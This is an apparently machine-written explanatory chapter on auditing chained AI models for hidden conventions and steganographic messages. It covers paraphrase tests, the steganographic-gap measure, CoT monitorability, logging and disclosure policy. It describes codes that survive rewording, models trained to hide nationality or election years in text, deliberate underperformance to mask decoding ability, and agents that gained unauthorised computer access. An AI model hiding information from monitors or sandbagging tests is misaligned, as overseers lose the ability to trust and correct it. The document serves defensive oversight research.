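*Optima* combined two pressures, brevity and joint training, with a readability term that worked against both. When Chen and colleagues removed the length penalty from the most balanced version, its conversations became four times as long. They did not measure whether people found the longer messages easier to follow, so the results can't show how much of the loss of readability came from brevity and how much from joint training.

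## How to audit a chain of models

An auditor of a chained system wants to know whether a message affects the next model through the meaning a person would read in it. One model may write in a hand-off note that a repair is complete, and the next may act as if it were. But the second model could also be responding to the word order, a stock phrase or a word that has acquired a second meaning. Reading the note can't distinguish these cases, so the auditor also has to change the message or its reader and measure how the result changes.

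The measurement needs a baseline, which is the consumer's success rate without the message. If the consumer succeeds 50 percent of the time without the message and 80 percent with it, the message adds 30 percentage points. A change that lowers success from 80 to 65 percent removes half of that benefit. If the consumer succeeded only 20 percent of the time without the message, the same drop would remove a quarter of the benefit.

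### Giving the message to another reader

The simplest test is to give the same messages to people, or to an unrelated model, and have them do the consumer's task. If they gain about as much as the consumer does, the messages probably don't depend on a private convention. Researchers used this test to find the gap between an image retriever and crowd workers.

People's ratings of a message are a poor substitute for testing how well they can use it. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) reports such ratings from four user studies, each of a different kind of reasoning text. Participants rated DeepSeek-R1's reasoning lowest on every measure of interpretability and verified reasoning generated by an algorithm highest. But a false summary can also be easy to follow, so an auditor should have people answer questions or make decisions using the message.

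A substitute model may fail to use an intermediate output simply because it is weak, even if the original pair has no private convention. If it succeeds, the pair may still have a convention that the substitute picked up by sharing a developer or training data with the downstream model. Even success with an unrelated model doesn't show that a person could understand the output, since some garbled prompts work on models from several developers.

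Besides testing other models, Sullivan and Koller had the writer itself guess the answer from part of its reasoning. If the writer can predict the answer from its own text but an equally capable model can't, the text may contain a private convention. If neither can, the information is probably missing from the text.

### Rewording the message

An auditor can have another model paraphrase the message, then give the paraphrase to the downstream model that received the original. If the original helped because of its particular words, their order or the formatting, the benefit should shrink.

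Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, studied rewording as a defence against encoded reasoning. To create an example of such reasoning, they trained GPT-3.5 to agree with users' politics. Each user gave a birth year and an opinion of the president elected when they were a certain age, so the model had to work out the election year. The researchers taught it to begin its answer with one of 18 bland sentences, each standing for a year. For example, "To finalize my beliefs, I will deliberate over the matter at hand" meant 1972. The model matched the user's politics 80 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent when it answered directly. Starting with a random sentence from the list did not help, so the benefit came from the encoded year.

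Roger and Greenblatt then wrote programs that hid random bits in ordinary answers, had GPT-3.5 reword the answers, and tried to recover the bits. If a message has $n$ bits and the decoder recovers it perfectly a fraction $f$ of the time, they estimate the hidden capacity as

$$C = n - H(f) - (1-f)\log_2(2^n-1)$$

Here $H(f)$ is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether a given attempt succeeds. It is 0 when the decoder is always right and 1 when it is right half the time. With 16 possible opening sentences, $n$ is 4. A decoder that is always right receives 4 bits, one that is right half the time receives about 1, and one that is right once in 16 attempts is guessing and receives none. After rewording, almost every scheme carried less than 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text, which is enough to pick one of eight options.

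Rewording lowered the quality of answers to open-ended requests by about 8 percent but had little effect on mathematical reasoning. It also fails to remove information encoded in a choice that the rewriter can't interpret. For example, if a program calls two functions in a certain order, a weak rewriter may be unable to determine whether swapping them is safe.

Developers could also put a rewriter between stages during training. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) argues that this could prevent drift, because text that the rewriter misunderstands would lead to worse results. The producer might still learn a code that survives rewriting, so the paper suggests using a very different rewriter after training, in the hope that the code would not survive both.

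### Why the auditor must also reword ordinary text

*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) tested how well rewording detects codes known to be present. Usman Anwar, who also worked on the mutual-information reward, and his colleagues trained a Qwen3 model to summarise loan applications and to predict the decision from the summary alone. The decision depended on the applicant's nationality, which each summary conveyed through one of six codes. A reader who knew only the applicant's finances could predict the decision correctly about 70 percent of the time.

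The trained model was right every time with the original summaries. The table shows its accuracy after light and aggressive rewording. The last column shows its lead on the original summaries over a model that did not know the code.

| How the summary conveyed nationality | Light rewording | Aggressive rewording | Lead over uninformed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headings in capitals or lower case | 100% | 61% | 52 points |
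| Numbered or dashed lists | 96% | 74% | 34 points |
| "Employment" or "job" | 84% | 38% | 28 points |
| Active or passive sentences | 50% | 52% | 27 points |
| Neutral tone, or invented categories of risk | 100% | 95% | 48 points |
| Favourable or unfavourable reading of the same facts | 100% | 100% | 28 points |

The codes in the last two rows survived because they depend on meaning, which a rewriter tries to preserve. But light rewording also left three of the four simpler codes largely intact. Anwar and colleagues adapted their instructions for light rewording from those Roger used in 2025 to test Claude's reasoning for hidden content, so Roger's reassuring result is weaker evidence than it first appears. However, the codes in the loan experiment were planted, and mathematical reasoning may offer fewer places to hide a code.

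A large loss after rewording can also mislead, because the rewriter may have damaged the content. The aggressive rewriter sometimes changed annual expenses of $18,742 into monthly ones, or turned 12 years into "a decade and a half". A model that compared the versions found damaged content in 16 percent of pairs, versus 3 percent for light rewording.

As a control, an auditor therefore also needs to reword messages that people wrote for the same task. No training shaped these messages to suit the consumer, so any loss comes from the rewriter's mistakes or from the consumer's trouble with the rewriter's style. If rewording lowers success by 15 points with the human messages and 18 with the model's, only 3 points need another explanation. The human messages should match the model's in length and technical detail, because a rewriter is more likely to damage a page of figures than a short email.

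Anwar and colleagues ran a similar control on model-written summaries that contained no code. Aggressive rewording lowered a reader's overall accuracy only from 69 to 66 percent, but accuracy on loans marked for rejection fell from 67 to 59 percent, while accuracy on loans marked for acceptance rose from 71 to 74 percent. The vaguer wording had removed some of the bad news. An auditor who looked only at the average would have missed most of the drop on rejected loans.

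### Changing a stated fact

An auditor can also change one fact in a message and leave the rest alone. Before running the test, the auditor writes down how a competent reader would respond. If a maintenance note says the left pump is faulty and the auditor changes "left" to "right", a reader would send the technician to the right pump. If the downstream model still chooses the left pump, it is not relying on that word as a person would.

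This test can reveal a code that remains after rewording. In the invented bridge example, the consumer treated "failed" as a label for any defect. An auditor could add "failed" to the description of a sound bearing. A human engineer reading that description would probably close the bridge, so if the consumer only schedules routine maintenance, it must be interpreting the word more loosely.

But an edit may have no effect because the consumer also gets the original fact from another source, such as the user's question. The auditor should remove the fact from those sources and change every mention in the message, since a contradiction could confuse any reader. Even if the consumer responds correctly to one edit, it may not use the other facts. In the descriptions of activations, for example, one edit changed Claude's couplet, but most reversed claims had little effect on a smaller model's reconstructions.

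### Comparing informed and uninformed readers

Anwar and colleagues turn the exchange of readers into a measure of hidden information, which they call the steganographic gap. Let $I_{\text{rec}}$ be the improvement that the message gives a reader who knows the convention, and $I_{\text{sen}}$ the improvement it gives a similarly capable reader who doesn't. The gap and its normalised form are

$$\Delta = I_{\text{rec}} - I_{\text{sen}}, \qquad \tilde{\Delta} = 1 - \frac{I_{\text{sen}}}{I_{\text{rec}}}$$

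A normalised gap of 0 means that both readers benefit equally, and a gap of 1 means that only the informed reader benefits.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model to track a coin while writing "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails. The reasoning raised the model's own accuracy by 52 points. It raised the accuracy of a model that could decode only "Sun" and "Moon" by 37 points, a normalised gap of 0.29. For a model that could decode none of the code words, the gap was 0.92.

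The measure detected all six loan codes, including the two that rewording missed, but it can give false alarms when the uninformed reader is weaker or unfamiliar with the format. With the code based on headings, the uninformed model was right 48 percent of the time, and 65 percent when it first rewrote each summary in its own style. About a third of the apparent gap was therefore not hidden information.

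A closely related reader can cause the opposite error. When Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher, ordinary GPT-4.1 recovered more from the text than GPT-5 did. They suggest that sharing an origin with the trained model may have helped ordinary GPT-4.1, or that GPT-5's stricter safeguards interfered.

The result also depends on the question. In another test, a cipher scrambled the words of some reasoning but left the numbers readable. Both readers could still use the numbers to answer mathematics questions, so the gap was close to zero. When the task was to find remarks about being tested, the gap rose sharply.

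A message with no gap can still be misleading. In a different loan experiment, a model learned to write positive or negative summaries depending on the applicant's nationality, and an untrained model could predict the decisions from them equally well. A person would probably assume the tone reflected the applicant's finances. An auditor would have to compare the summaries with the applications to discover that it reflected nationality instead.

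### A worked example

In this invented example, two companies use chained models to repair computer faults. In each system, a producer model writes a note about the fault and a consumer model chooses a repair. The auditor measures how often the repair works, and also gives notes written by human engineers to each consumer.

| Invented test | System one | System two |
|---|---|---|
| Original notes | 82% | 82% |
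| Reworded notes | 80% | 61% |
| Original notes, different consumer | 79% | 55% |
| No notes, either consumer | 50% | 50% |
| Human notes | 80% | 80% |
| Reworded human notes | 78% | 78% |

The original notes add 32 points in both systems. System one keeps 30 of these after rewording and 29 with the different consumer, while system two keeps only 11 and 5. Rewording the human notes lowers the score by only 2 points, so the rewriter's mistakes are unlikely to explain system two's loss of 21. If the human notes had fallen from 80 to 60 percent, system two's loss would not have been evidence of a private convention.

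The auditor should also check that the different consumer does well with human notes. If it does, its poor result in system two probably comes from the wording of the notes rather than a lack of ability. The auditor can't tell from these figures whether the wording is harmless shorthand or hides something. Either way, an investigator reading system two's logs could easily misunderstand them.

System one's notes could still contain a code based on meaning. Suppose the auditor changes the name of the faulty server in 50 notes from each system and removes the original name from the consumer's other inputs. System one's consumer repairs the newly named server 46 times, while system two's does so 14 times. This shows that system one uses server names much as a person would. To learn whether it uses other kinds of facts normally, the auditor would have to edit those too.

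### Steps that look important

An auditor who reads a long chain of thought may look for the step that settled the answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether the text reveals which steps matter. For a step $a$ that follows text $s$, they define its importance as

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

$V(s)$ is the probability that the model reaches its original final answer if it continues from just before the step, and $Q(s,a)$ is the probability if it continues from just after. Each estimate used 50 continuations from the relevant point.

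In one geometry solution, the model checked its work twice in similar words. One check had no effect on the probability, while the other uncovered a sign error and raised it from about 52 to 94 percent. Du and colleagues counted a step as consequential if they were at least 95 percent confident that it changed the probability by more than 10 points. Only 1.8 percent of the steps in their main test qualified.

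Du and colleagues used language models rather than people as readers, and scored how well each one ranked the consequential steps above the rest. Random ranking would score about 0.02, and noise in the estimates limited even a perfect reader to roughly 0.6. The best model without special training scored about a ninth of the achievable level. Models trained on labelled steps reached 0.28 to 0.30 when the final answer was wrong, but only 0.065 to 0.10 when it was right. Wrong answers may be easier partly because the consequential step is often the one that states the answer.

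Reasoning can also look like deliberation when the answer is already settled. Du and colleagues gave a small model 100 moral disputes to judge. When the prompt didn't suggest a verdict, 58 percent of the model's responses contained at least one consequential step, compared with 15 percent when it did.

An auditor who can run the model should measure which steps matter before drawing conclusions from how they read. However, a calculation that the answer requires scores zero if the model would reliably have done it anyway. The method also takes a lot of compute, since a chain of 300 steps needs 15,000 continuations. The study covered small Qwen3 models and mostly mathematics, so it doesn't show how well people would interpret a frontier model's reasoning.

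### Results, actions and records

Every message in a chain can pass these tests while the system as a whole does something wrong. An auditor should check the final result against evidence from outside the chain and check what the agents did. The auditor should read records of actions alongside the text, because monitors in OpenAI's tests did worse when they saw only actions.

An agent's transcript can leave out much of what the agent did. *AgentSpy* (2026) points out that when an agent runs a script, the transcript contains the command but not the files the script opened, the computers it contacted or the other programs it started. AgentSpy records these events at the boundary between the agent and the operating system. In one task, an agent had to find invented references in a bibliography. None of the online checks in its instructions succeeded, so it relied on the form of the identifiers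 and a missing database entry. It still solved the task, so an auditor who looked only at its answer would have missed the failed checks.

The messages also need to be stored with what the sender knew when it wrote them. *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (2026) explains why a log of messages alone is insufficient. Let $\mu(s)$ be the probability that the sender observes state $s$, and $Q(z \mid s)$ the probability that it then writes message $z$. A monitor who sees only messages can learn no more about the sender than

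$$\bar{Q}(z) = \sum_s \mu(s)\,Q(z \mid s)$$

Suppose a machine is faulty half the time. One inspector reports "fault" exactly when there is a fault, and another exactly when there isn't. Both report "fault" half the time ($\bar{Q}(\text{fault}) = 0.5$), so their logs look the same. If the receiver reacts only to the message, its actions look the same too, and collecting more messages won't distinguish the inspectors. A trusted record that pairs each message with the state of the machine would expose the second inspector immediately.

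For each message, a developer should therefore keep:

- the producer's input, instructions and model version
- the message itself
- the consumer's output and actions
- the final result

If the stages pass internal states instead of words, the developer should keep either the states or everything needed to recreate them.

Later investigators must also be able to interpret the log. *The Khipu Problem* (2026), named after the knotted cords that Andean peoples used to keep records, argues that institutions can keep all the traces of an event and still be unable to read them. It recommends preserving who requested the work, what role each participant had, who approved it, what the evidence covered and how the work ended.

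The auditor also needs a record, for each stage, of whether the developer trained it on another stage's success and, if so, which one. This helps the auditor choose what to test first.

| How the developer produced the messages | What to test first |
|---|---|
| Trained producer and consumer together | Whether people and unrelated models can use the messages |
| Trained the producer against a frozen model | Whether readers from other model families can use them, because the text may suit that model's quirks |
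| Penalised long messages | Whether people can recover missing labels and steps |
| Rewarded the text for pleasing a grader | Whether the text leaves out actions that the grader would punish |
| Used prompts only | Whether the messages are true, and whether the instructions or history define private terms |

The record should include the source of any model-written training text. A model trained to imitate another model's reasoning may adopt that model's conventions, even if nobody rewarded the new model for using them.

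### Preserving the evidence

*Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor and colleagues, identifies more than twenty ways today's methods for overseeing AI could become less effective. Several concern messages; for example, agents might store memories as lists of numbers instead of text, or reason in internal states that people can't read. UK AISI's summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, lists communication between agents as one of four places to look for evidence, alongside internal activations, reasoning text and external actions. It warns that some losses could go unnoticed because developers don't routinely measure the properties that oversight relies on.

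The report recommends using several methods of oversight, tracking whether they still work, designing systems to preserve them, and researching replacements. It advises developers to leave their most informative and fragile sources of evidence out of training. For example, if they train a model only on its final answers and actions, its reasoning can still serve as a separate check. This works only if the reasoning doesn't become uninformative for the same reasons as the answers and actions. The report also calls for logs detailed enough to reproduce and investigate worrying behaviour.

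These recommendations draw on existing research and expert judgement, but the experts disagreed on whether reasoning in internal states will replace reasoning in text, and on whether monitoring actions and blocking suspicious ones would be enough to prevent harm. In a personal note, Taylor describes current oversight as "Not great, not terrible" and lists logging and incident response among the neglected areas.

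Outsiders can't run most of these tests on a company's internal models. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies for three kinds of disclosure:

1. Regular reports, checked by outsiders, on how much reasoning or communication their designs allow outside readable text.
2. Regular evidence about how monitorable their models are, with access for outside experts to the full results and to the models for experiments of their own.
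3. A published policy on designs that could make monitoring harder, including how the company weighs monitoring against performance.

The proposal covers internal models, including research prototypes, that are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Waiting for a public release could be too late, because abandoning a design is cheaper for a company early in development.

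For the first report, Redwood Research suggests a measure from Google DeepMind called opaque serial depth, which is roughly the longest sequence of computing steps a model can perform without writing readable text. In an ordinary transformer, this depth is proportional to the number of layers. For example, a hypothetical 60-layer model that runs 40 of its layers five times has a depth of 220 layers instead of 60. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) describes a version that a company can calculate before training, from the planned design, training method and settings.

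The measure shows how much hidden reasoning a design permits, not how much a model actually does. It can also miss communication between agents, since passing a KV cache may convey a lot of information while adding little depth. Redwood Research therefore wants companies to state separately whether their agents share caches or keep memories in internal states.

### Why filters on text can't catch everything

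A developer who places a filter between stages to block harmful messages still needs audits. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) argues that a filter that has to recognise meaning can't be complete, because some questions about meaning are undecidable, so no program can answer every case correctly. An attacker can also assemble a forbidden output from permitted parts. For example, one message might contain a server's address and a later one half of a password, and a filter that examines each message separately may find nothing wrong with either.

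The paper instead proposes limiting agents to message formats whose rules a program can always check. A system could require a status field to contain only "passed" or "failed", which leaves little room for a private vocabulary. But an agent can still report "passed" when the test failed, so the developer has to compare the message with the test result. The choice between the two words can also carry a hidden bit of information. A filter that misses some harmful messages can still catch many others, so the argument is against relying on filters alone.

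### Cost, trade secrets and coverage

In 2023, Roger and Greenblatt estimated that having GPT-3.5 reword everything GPT-4 wrote would add about 5 percent to the price and 50 percent to the waiting time. An auditor can avoid the delay by testing a sample of stored messages. In the worked example, about 70 tasks for each version of the notes would usually be enough to detect system two's fall from 82 to 61 percent. Detecting system one's fall from 82 to 80 percent would take about 6,000 for each version. A small sample can therefore reveal a severe problem, but it can't show that a system has none.

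Preserving readable messages may also mean giving up performance or another safety method. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that rewarding individual reasoning steps might be worthwhile even if it makes reasoning harder to monitor. It also warns that commercial pressure could make reasoning less informative. Published results would let outsiders judge whether a company had a good reason for the tradeoff.

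Companies may object that these disclosures would reveal trade secrets. Redwood Research accepts that companies would have to share some intellectual property, but proposes showing the full results only to outside experts and removing sensitive details from the public version. For example, a company could give its model's depth as a multiple of the depth of a known open-weight model. Redwood Research also suggests that the experts may not need to see the design if they can interview employees and employees can report false statements to them. This would protect more secrets, but it relies on employees knowing about a problem and being willing to report it.

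Coverage is harder to fix, because the steganographic gap can miss information that is irrelevant to the auditor's task or that affects behaviour only later. A model that recognises the test might also perform badly on purpose to hide what it can decode. Anwar and colleagues recommend using many tasks based on specific threats and several comparison readers whose identity the model doesn't know. This would make it harder for such a model to judge how badly to perform, but no set of tests can include every situation the system will meet.

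Complete logs let investigators return to cases that nobody thought to test. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) argues that accountability requires AI systems that people can examine. It cites OpenAI's internal agents, which worked over several days to gain unauthorised access to computers belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After an incident like this, investigators need to establish what information each agent had and when. That is possible only if the developer kept the agents' messages and people can still interpret them.
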